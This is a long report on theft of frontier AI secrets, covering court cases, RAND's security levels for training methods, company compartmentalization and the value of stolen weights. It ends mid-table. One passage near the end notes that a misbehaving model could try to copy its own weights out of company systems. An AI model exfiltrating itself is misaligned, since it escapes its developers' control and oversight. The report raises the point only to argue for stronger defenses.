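District Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI on June 15, 2026. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the new version still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, and the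 judge did not let xAI rewrite it again.

A judge at this stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. xAI therefore lost before anyone had tested its evidence. The ruling didn't decide whether the engineer had copied files, which is the subject of the separate suit against him.

A company can often find out from its own logs that a departing employee copied files. It is much less likely to find out what a competitor knew about the files or did with them, and without that evidence it can sue only the former employee.

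### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft of AI technology for a foreign venture involved confidential documents, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarizes the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China. He pitched investors an AI supercomputer based on adapted copies of Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

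The documents described how Google trains and runs large models on thousands of chips at once. They covered the design of its own AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes the chips work together. This information is much closer to a method than to a finished model, but it is harder to use elsewhere than a training trick because anyone copying Google's chips would still have to get them manufactured.

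Ding couldn't have memorized these 2,000 pages, which would take 100 hours to read aloud at three minutes a page. But as plain text they would take up only about six megabytes, too little for a limit on network traffic to stop.

Prosecutors charged the Google engineer with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were treating violations of Google's workplace rules as crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, and the FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

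On August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and the judge found too little evidence of that. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he said he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but he let the seven theft convictions stand.

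Each of those carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

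Whether Ding meant to help the Chinese government matters a lot in court but less for security, because Google's designs would have ended up at a Chinese company either way. The copying went on for about a year, so the case better supports detecting unusual copying early than relying on prosecutors afterwards.

### Applicants under false identities

Ding worked at Google under his own name for three years before the thefts began. Others may apply for jobs intending to steal. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes this passage and notes Anthropic's further warning that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join.

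This is evidence that false applicants exist, but not that they have taken anything. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Constantin doesn't mention any impostor whom Anthropic hired. Some applicants may not be after secrets. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs, often mainly to earn salaries for their government. Still, such an impostor could probably sell or pass on whatever the job gave access to.

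### The dispute over foreign-born researchers

Cases like Ding's lead some people to call for stricter screening of foreign-born staff. The risk is real, because foreign governments have a strong interest in AI methods and can put pressure on people whose families still live within their reach. The experts RAND consulted also saw insiders as a primary threat.

However, the public cases provide little support for a broad policy. Ding is one person, and the judge rejected the claim that he was spying for China. Prosecutors haven't charged the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI recording case with spying. Google would probably have learned nothing about Ding's thefts from a background check in 2019, because he began them in 2022.

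American developers depend heavily on people from abroad. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab, it named 11 newly hired researchers. All were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to The New York Times. Anthropic told investors that changes to immigration policy might make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified employees. In 2023 it had written to the US government that there weren't enough qualified Americans and that it had filled some advanced positions through the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

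Employers have an interest in saying this, since a larger pool of applicants helps them whether or not it helps the country. The Trump administration took the opposite view in September 2025, when it announced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B petitions. It said the fee would stop abuse of the program and the undercutting of American wages, and protect national security. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down in June 2026, although another judge had upheld it. The administration has appealed, and court orders still block it from collecting the fee. It has also proposed a separate H-1B fee of $103,265, which TechNet, a trade association that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta, has asked it to withdraw.

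The fee isn't really a security measure, because a spy with a rich sponsor pays the same as an honest graduate. It's also trivial compared with a star researcher's pay. If it takes effect, it will mostly discourage startups and the hiring of junior people, some of whom would have become stars within a few years.

Screening for spies also means rejecting some honest researchers. Suppose 1,000 foreign researchers apply to American developers and two of them are spies. A process that catches half of the spies and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else would stop one spy and turn away about 50 honest researchers. That might be worth it if the spy would have reached the most valuable secrets. It looks much worse if several of the 50 take their tacit knowledge to a Chinese competitor.

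Nobody has published good estimates of these rates, but the Hoover figures count against excluding people by nationality. Keeping Chinese researchers out of American companies would do little to a Chinese workforce that mostly trained at home, and it would deprive those companies of people they rely on. Verifying applicants' identities, by contrast, deals directly with the threat Anthropic described and should put off very few honest candidates.

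## How developers protect methods, and what it costs them

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort the options for protecting training methods into five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. The options range from checking that job applicants are who they claim to be, which costs a company very little, to measures meant to stop a determined foreign intelligence service, which cost far more and could include telling researchers where they may travel, work and even live.

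### RAND's five levels for methods

Each new level includes the old level of the same number and adds a few measures for methods, so ISL1 includes all of WSL1, ISL2 includes all of WSL2, and so on. Someone who steals a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it, so a company can't fully protect its methods while leaving its weights exposed. But a company that thinks thieves mostly want its weights might reasonably keep them at WSL4 and its methods at ISL2.

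ISL1 should stop amateurs. Nearly all of it is routine protection the company already needs for its weights, such as multifactor login and encrypted disks. The few additions include software that looks for intruders on important machines.

ISL2, which is meant to protect against professional hackers looking for easy targets, introduces need-to-know sharing. Teams show sensitive research only to colleagues who need it for their work, and managers decide who needs what without a formal system. The company also trains staff to be careful about what they say, follows a set procedure when people leave, and protects whistleblowers. It limits the use of its own secret methods as training data, presumably because a model trained on them might repeat them to a customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many of these measures are a small burden for the protection they give.

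ISL3 covers threats from crime syndicates and the company's own employees. The company now divides its research into formal compartments. Each has a code name, a list of people allowed in and its own confidentiality agreement, and the login system keeps everyone else out. An insider-risk program screens new hires and spot-checks desks and devices. It also uses software that learns each employee's normal behavior and raises an alarm when it changes, for example when someone opens far more files than usual. Researchers can't use their own laptops or plug in a USB drive. They would notice these restrictions, but defense contractors already work in much the same way.

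RAND designed ISL4 to protect against the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and at this level security begins to change how researchers work. Systems that run the most sensitive methods have no connection to the public internet. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. Researchers need permission for foreign travel, have to report relationships that a spy might exploit, and may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Security staff review papers and posts that touch on sensitive work. The company also sets canary traps, giving different people slightly different versions of a secret so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever received it.

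ISL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states care about most. Only staff with a government security clearance or equivalent may learn the most sensitive methods. They can't work on those methods remotely, discuss them outside approved areas or belong to a second top-level compartment. RAND's list also includes on-site living quarters. Some of these measures would take years to set up and might require government help. RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations.

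In the United States, a security clearance normally requires citizenship, and ISL5 also rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. An American developer at ISL5 would therefore have to keep many of its immigrant researchers away from its best methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect high security to disrupt daily work more when it covers methods than when it covers weights, because a company can restrict access to a file without limiting what its employees talk about.

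### One training recipe at three levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company. One team has found a training recipe that needs much less compute than competitors use to get the same result. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that chooses training data, wants to know how the compute savings depend on the data mix.

If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy on her laptop. Under ISL1, the company stores the recipe more securely, but any employee with a login can still open it.

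At ISL2, only the recipe team and people with an explicit need can open the files. Chen's request goes through her manager to the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data. A hacker who gets into Chen's account finds the summary but not the recipe.

At ISL3 Chen still gets a summary, but the company controls how it reaches her. The recipe belongs to a compartment code-named ALPINE, and Chen to one called SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes the summary, leaving out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that records every transfer. The system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who tried to collect summaries from one compartment after another would leave a conspicuous record.

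At ISL4, two ALPINE staff have to approve the request. The summary carries a marker that identifies Chen's copy, and the operating system tracks any document she creates from it. An attacker who took over every SUMMIT server still couldn't read ALPINE's files, because the two projects use different encryption keys.

The number of people who can read the recipe falls most sharply at ISL2, one of the cheap levels. ISL3 and ISL4 mainly make that limit harder to get around and leaks easier to trace. None of the three levels stops a member of the recipe team from describing the recipe to an outsider in conversation.

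The example also assumes that Chen knows what to ask. If her data were causing a problem in the recipe that the ALPINE team hadn't noticed, she might be the best person to spot it, but she would have to read the recipe first.

### What companies have done

OpenAI had adopted some of these practices by mid-2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) and The Decoder summarize a Financial Times story from that July. OpenAI was running sensitive projects in "tents", where only employees admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it with the people working on it. It had also installed fingerprint scanners at sensitive labs and kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection.

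Two more reports appeared in the fall of 2026, after the arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) draws on The Wall Street Journal, and Constantin on the Financial Times. The table sorts the main measures by what they are most likely to protect.

| Measure | Company | Reported | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tented projects | OpenAI | July 2025 | Methods |
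| Internal systems offline by default | OpenAI | July 2025 | Weights |
| Stricter entry rules at data centers | OpenAI | July 2025 | Weights |
| Fingerprint scans at sensitive labs | OpenAI | July 2025 | Both |
| Privacy screens on public transit, wiped whiteboards | Leading AI companies | October 2026 | Methods |
| Approval by several employees to open core datasets | Anthropic | October 2026 | Data |
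| Software that checks access logs for suspicious behavior | Google | October 2026 (in use since 2018) | Both |
| Turnstiles, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms | OpenAI | November 2026 | Methods |
| "Internal risk" staff recruited from US intelligence | Anthropic | November 2026 | Both |
| A building that other staff can't enter | Meta (Superintelligence Lab) | November 2026 | Methods |

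According to The Decoder, OpenAI's offline rule is meant to protect weights. The rule also makes it harder to send out training code, but it doesn't restrict what employees say. The tents and the closed building, by contrast, limit who hears about a technique. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

The companies have also recruited former intelligence and counterintelligence officials. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Constantin reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. According to The Korea Daily, OpenAI's security briefings include old cases in which foreign intelligence services sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA.

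DeepSeek's release of R1 seems to have sped up an OpenAI security program that was already under way. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI tightened security faster after the release, while OpenAI told the Financial Times that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and that no particular incident had prompted them. In 2024, OpenAI had already restricted information about o1 to approved staff, and Paul Nakasone, the retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, joined its board that June.

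Most of the new measures also wouldn't stop distillation, which was OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek. If R1 did prompt the tents, it probably did so by making OpenAI more worried about Chinese competition in general.

The secrecy around o1 is a rough test of how well compartments work. No rival released a comparable model first, even though Reuters had reported the project's code name, Strawberry, and its general aim in July 2024. Compartments didn't protect the method for long after o1's release, but they may have protected it for as long as they could.

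Monitoring has a less encouraging record. Google has used software called Facade to look for suspicious access since 2018, yet Linwei Ding uploaded confidential files for about a year from May 2022. According to his indictment, he pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

These practices resemble parts of ISL3 and ISL4, but a company reaches a level only when its protection is equal to that level's full set of measures. The incidents of 2026 suggest that gaps remained. Cathedral reached Slack conversations at Anthropic through ordinary business software, and somebody hid a recorder at OpenAI more than a year after the company had tightened access to its labs.

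### Publishing less

A developer can also protect a method by delaying its publication or not publishing it at all. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. One researcher told the newspaper that he couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies would still let its teams publish and contribute to the wider field.

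A six-month embargo on publishing a paper is sensible if the aim is to protect a lead. Rivals needed about four months to produce their own reasoning models, so the embargo covers most of the period in which a simple idea is worth hiding, and other researchers still get the paper eventually.

According to the same story, Google DeepMind had also become more reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad next to competitors. A review meant to protect training secrets can easily end up protecting a company's reputation, and outsiders can't tell why the company held back a given paper.

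### What Anthropic's delay is for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws to slow frontier AI and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own, including postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The passage doesn't mention methods.

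Amodei writes about delaying a model that Anthropic hasn't begun to train, though Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes this as a delay to a model's release. Amodei also mentions a separate pause on releasing new frontier models, which will last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse.

It makes sense that a training delay would be meant to protect weights. The next model's weights don't exist yet, so Anthropic can finish securing the servers before the weights are on them. Its methods are already in its code and known to its researchers, so starting the training run in January instead of November doesn't make them any less exposed. Some of the new security will probably protect methods too.

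By Amodei's own account, the delay is a significant setback. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing the full six weeks would erase about 12 to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over China. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing its models.

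Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic really loses from the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. That is possible, but according to Johnson, Amodei has also said the delay could last longer if safety and security aren't good enough by January.

### What companies asked of government

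Amodei had wanted help against industrial espionage since at least March 2025, when he spoke at CFR. In written advice to the White House that month, Anthropic asked more specifically for classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for people in the industry, and new security standards for AI infrastructure.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, partly addressed this. It recommended that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI standards center work with leading developers to protect "AI innovations" from hackers and insiders, a phrase broad enough to cover both methods and weights. The plan also called for standards for high-security data centers that would handle sensitive government work. It didn't require companies to protect anything,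 and it encouraged them to release open-weight models.

By the end of the year, Anthropic was putting other requests first. In December its head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, asked Congress for four things:

- strict export controls on AI chips
- tighter controls on the machines that make chips
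- an end to the loopholes that let Chinese companies use chips and frontier models remotely
- common voluntary standards for trustworthy AI among allies

None of the four items on Chhabra's list is about secrets inside AI companies. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up, which fits Amodei's ranking from March that put chips first. The hearing was about competition with China in general, so the list doesn't show that Anthropic had lost interest in espionage.

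In 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, focused on espionage in testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he proposed a lasting security agreement between the government and frontier developers. The government would share classified warnings, help investigate suspicious employees and vet staff. In return, companies would meet serious standards for monitoring, access to sensitive systems and supplier security.

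This is close to what Anthropic had requested more than a year earlier, which suggests that the government hadn't yet built anything lasting. Help with vetting would be especially useful, because an ordinary background check doesn't reveal what an intelligence agency knows about an applicant. Feith also acknowledged that stricter rules pose a difficulty, because AI researchers travel, publish and change jobs, and he thought this openness both helped American innovation and gave spies more ways in.

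Security for methods isn't one of the main proposals in Amodei's November 2026 essay either. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three China-related bills that Amodei supports, all concerning chip controls.

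### Slower research

The tents at OpenAI made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to SiliconANGLE. The same person said the company had over time given more people the information they needed, so some of the trouble may have come from rules that were too strict at first.

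Nobody has published a measurement of how much such rules slow research, but a rough calculation shows that even a small slowdown can cancel the benefit of secrecy if it lasts. Suppose secrecy puts a rival four months further behind than it would otherwise be. If the same rules slow the company's own research by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year, and a rival working at its usual pace makes up the four months in 40 months. With a 50% slowdown, the rival makes them up in eight months.

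Secrecy works better against a rival that mostly copies than against another American developer that does its own research and hasn't adopted the same rules. When secrecy slows the leader's research, it also slows the copier, but the independent competitor can gain ground. American developers therefore have a good reason to tighten security together, so that none of them falls behind the others for doing it.

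The experts whom RAND consulted had much the same argument. They generally agreed that strict security was needed and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the expense for a particular company. More evidence about espionage might not settle this, because the answer also depends on how much a company's secrets are worth and how soon rivals would discover them on their own.

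### Brundage's case against giving up

Some people conclude that AI companies can't protect their systems from a capable state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, calls them "security doomers" in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He wrote the essay soon after GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025.

He takes the pessimists' worries seriously. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they can spend enormous sums. Iran guarded its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz very carefully, but the United States and Israel still sabotaged it in an operation that reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Meanwhile, no AI company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If new rules cut a company's research speed by half, or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor, the company couldn't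 keep them in place.

Brundage also thinks that requiring security clearances for everyone at frontier companies is unworkable, because too many key people aren't citizens. AI research depends on conversation and broad access, while maintaining an old nuclear weapon may not. Extreme security measures could therefore destroy the advantage they are meant to protect.

He proposes protecting fewer things and making protection cheaper. He suspects that guarding a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because they are so easy to pass on. He would guard some of them for a while and put the large shared effort into protecting weights, which most employees never need to touch. His model is the handful of private keys that secure much of the internet. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, but very few can access them.

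He wants governments and companies to share the cost, for example by funding chips that protect weights during use and by publishing secure designs that any developer can copy. A company left to fund its own security will probably spend too little, because it may pay nothing for a theft that the public never learns about, even if the theft harms its users and the country.

That argument for public money applies at least as well to methods, because their theft is harder to notice. RAND's levels, published after Brundage's essay, give a company options between guarding every method and guarding hardly any. His objection is strong against applying ISL4 or ISL5 to everything a company knows, but weak against ISL2, where a researcher sometimes has to ask a manager before seeing another team's work. A company that accepts his reasoning could still keep most of its research at ISL2 or ISL3 and save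 the strictest rules for the few methods that rivals are unlikely to find soon.

### Less exchange and less scrutiny

Secrecy also hinders AI safety researchers outside the companies. Aschenbrenner has said that the leak OpenAI fired him for was a document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He considered this normal practice, but by his account OpenAI considered part of the document confidential. Whoever was right, employees who remember the case will probably be more reluctant to ask outsiders for advice.

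One reply is that companies can publish their safety research and keep the rest secret. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends partly on this, since he wants competitors to adopt the safety techniques it publishes. But safety research is hard to separate from commercial research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came largely from people worried about safety, and it also turned language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. A cautious reviewer could therefore find commercial secrets in many safety papers.

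Compartments can cause the same problem inside a company. A safety team that sees only the finished model may have trouble working out why it behaves strangely. If the cause was an odd reward during training, the people who could explain it may work in a compartment the safety team can't access.

Protecting methods also makes it harder for the public to check claims about AI progress. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR's judgment about how fast AI research is speeding up, which could affect everyone.

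Anthropic's main answer is to give a few outsiders more access. Johnson reports that it has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This is better than asking the public to trust the company. It also conflicts with compartmentalization, because every evaluator who learns how a model works could leak that information. Three outside organizations probably add little risk compared with the company's own staff, provided they meet the same security standards.

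Employees who see something wrong are another check. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns in public. RAND includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 upward, but ISL3 adds a separate confidentiality agreement for every compartment. Signing several of these agreements can leave employees unsure what they can lawfully tell a regulator, and employees with access to only one compartment may see too little to recognize a problem.

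## Why the weights of unreleased models may still matter most

Compartmentalization and travel rules protect knowledge of how to train a model. A thief who steals a finished model doesn't need most of that knowledge, and many people who work on AI security think the weights of a strong unreleased model are still an AI company's most valuable asset.

In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* (The Cipher Brief, 2025), Covino and Delaney argued that DeepSeek had shown how fragile America's lead in AI was, and that the lead would last only if companies kept unreleased models safe from theft and sabotage. A year after R1, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarized a discussion whose participants worried that security at the leading companies lagged behind the growing strategic value of weights.

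The weights of unreleased models may still matter most even if R1 made some thefts pointless. A thief gains only the stolen model's lead over the best model they could have gotten anyway. Suppose the best free model is four months behind the best public one and ten months behind the best unreleased one. If somebody then gives away a model as good as the best public one, a thief would gain nothing by stealing the public model's weights but would still gain six months by stealing the unreleased model's.

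### The gaps between free, public and unreleased models

How much this matters depends on how large the gaps between models are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed models available to customers.

| What the estimate covers | Lag of open-weight models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | About 3 months on average | October 2025 |
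| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Working out furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Hacking and other cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

Four months is a noticeable difference. Epoch AI compares it to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The same analysis finds that the lag was shortest around the release of R1, so people who concluded in January 2025 that weights were hardly worth stealing did so when the evidence for that view was strongest.

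On the other hand, free models can now do more. According to SemiAnalysis, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. A thief who only wants a good programming assistant therefore has less reason to steal one than in 2025, even though the gap between free models and the best models is wider.

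Outsiders can't accurately measure how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, but there are some clues. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, which it hadn't released, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of the two danger thresholds in its safety framework. It told the public eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By November it was releasing an updated version, which it described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The public therefore waited less than four months after the determination, although Astra had existed for some time before August 7.

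If a few months is typical, unreleased models are between six months and a year ahead of anything a thief can download. The gap may be growing, since Anthropic can still use its new frontier models internally while it pauses their release.

A lead of a given number of months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, rather than every eight as before. By that measure, a model eight months ahead used to be twice as capable and is now at least four times as capable.

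### What a thief gains from the weights

The simplest argument for protecting weights first is cost. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, puts the cost of a frontier training run at nearly $1 billion and adds that export controls are meant to keep the necessary chips from America's rivals. Stealing a finished model could therefore be much more attractive than training one. A thief who wants to catch up with the leader also has to steal the model before its public release, because waiting until then would leave the thief months behind.

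But a country that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model will probably also be short of chips to run one for millions of users. Covino and Delaney answer that Chinese developers could get around the chip controls through distillation, using a stolen model to train smaller and cheaper ones. DeepSeek's distilled models make this plausible, although the 32-billion-parameter one still did worse than R1 at competition math.

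Weights are also useful to people who could never train a model. A terrorist group can't do anything with a better training recipe, but it could ask a stolen model for help with a weapon. But according to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, the people who would gain most from help with a chemical or biological weapon have few or moderate resources and are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft, even at the level of RAND's third class of attacker. They would be more likely to get the weights secondhand, after a more capable thief had sold or published them, and a developer can't recall weights once they have spread.

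*Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that a company's most dangerous model may not be its most capable one. Developers keep versions without safeguards for testing, and sometimes train a version on subjects such as biology to find out how much harm it could do. A thief can usually remove safeguards with some further training, so stealing a version without them only saves work. A version with extra training in a dangerous subject would be more useful to the thief, who might not have the data or expertise to make it.

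Weights can also reveal part of the method. Anyone who has the file can work out the number of layers, their size and how the parts fit together, but can't read off the rewards, the training data or the list of failed experiments. AI Frontiers mentions that engineers at Google use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. Someone who stole a model like that might learn such things by asking it how the company does them.

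People worry most about the theft of models that can do AI research. Covino and Delaney thought that stolen internal models could help Chinese developers build the next generation by automating research or producing training data. AI Frontiers compares such a model to a tireless researcher who works at superhuman speed, and suggests that China's ability to build power plants and data centers quickly could then give it the advantage. If this is right, weights and methods can't be treated separately, because whoever steals the model can use it to develop new methods.

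Google is more cautious and expects faster AI research to come more from integrating models into a company's whole way of working than from the model alone. That seems mostly right, because an AI researcher needs experiment-tracking software, evaluation tools, datasets and a large cluster, and a stolen weight file includes none of these. But a capable state could rebuild much of this, and some of it leaks too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, the program that lets its models work as coding agents.

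Stolen weights also become outdated as the developer builds newer models. The thief can delay this by training the stolen model further, which may be cheap compared with the original training, as it was when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1.

Finally, outsiders sometimes use an unreleased model without taking its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through an outside contractor's access. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a member of the government's DOGE office accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Such access is serious, but the company can end it by canceling a password or key, whereas it can't stop someone who has the weights from running the model.

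### One stolen model and two thieves

An example shows how much the thief's chips matter. Suppose someone steals a model eight months ahead of the best public ones, which is probably a larger lead than usual. Say the model has 2.8 trillion weights, the size Tunguz (2026) gives for Kimi K3. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, so copying it at one megabyte per second would take 32 days.

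Twenty-four chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each could hold one copy of the model, with some memory left over for running it. Assume each copy can run 100 AI agents at once and each chip rents for $3 an hour.

A criminal group could rent 24 chips for about $630,000 a year and have 100 agents looking for ways into banks and hospitals, with nobody monitoring them. How good public models are matters little to the group if those models refuse to help. The stolen model gives it an advantage until a free model that anyone can download is equally good at hacking. Since free models trail public ones by six or seven months in that area, the advantage lasts 14 or 15 months from the theft, less the time spent copying.

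Now suppose the thief is a state with 100,000 chips and uses a tenth of them to run the model. It could run 416 copies and about 42,000 agents, and still have 90,000 chips for experiments. If its own developers are seven months behind public American models, which is the average lag of Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, they would normally need 15 months to build something as good as the stolen model. If the agents make their research 50% faster, they would need only ten months.

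The theft therefore saves the state five months of development, and it keeps that gain after the stolen model is out of date. Until then, its hackers and weapons designers can use a model 15 months ahead of its own. The five-month figure assumes that the agents make research 50% faster. If they make it only 10% faster, the state saves less than a month and a half. Given METR's assessment of Anthropic, 50% isn't absurd, but a thief wouldn't have Anthropic's tools or its experience of working with the model.

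The criminal group would have no use for methods, except perhaps to sell them. For the state, methods could be worth more than the weights. By the lead-time formula, a method that cuts the compute needed to a third is worth 12 months of progress to a developer whose methods improve threefold a year, if the developer wouldn't have found it anyway. That is more than the five months of lasting progress from the stolen model, though the state would have to train a model before benefiting.

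| Thief | Weights of an unreleased model | A secret training method |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or terrorists with a few dozen chips | A model without safeguards, about a year ahead of free ones | Nothing they can use themselves |
| A company with a large cluster | A model it can't openly sell, but can study and distill | Cheaper or better training, and hard for the victim to prove |
| A state with few chips | A model it could not have trained, in small numbers | Little until it gets more chips |
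| A state with many chips | Immediate use in hacking, weapons work and AI research | A gain in every later model, until others find the method |

The comparison supports putting weights first for anyone who mainly fears misuse, since the top row has no equivalent for methods. The case for this is much less clear for someone who mainly worries about competition between countries with large clusters. A state in the bottom row would ideally steal both weights and methods, because the methods would help it keep improving the stolen model.

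The example also suggests that a developer can't always keep the weights locked in a few machines. That works well for a model that only a small team is testing. But a company that uses its unreleased model for research on the scale of the state in the example runs hundreds of copies at once, and every machine running them needs protection. The copies are at least all in data centers, where the company can control what leaves the building.

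Another reason to guard the weights, which doesn't apply to methods, is that a badly behaved model could in principle try to copy itself out of the company's systems without any human thief. Google and *Closing the AI Security Gap* both call for security that would prevent this.

### Dean's forecast of both kinds of theft

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicts how well companies will protect weights and methods up to the end of 2027. Dean wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during that year, and it uses invented names for the leading American and Chinese companies. The predictions date from April 2025 and draw partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where participants strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

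Dean uses RAND's scale for weights but makes it stricter and more exact. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing a frontier model's weights within two months. For methods, he adds a separate scale, the secrets security level (SSL), which requires the company to keep the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte (about a third of a page) of the ten most useful kilobytes of research information from the past month.

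| Period | Forecast for weights at the leading American company | Forecast for methods |
|---|---|---|
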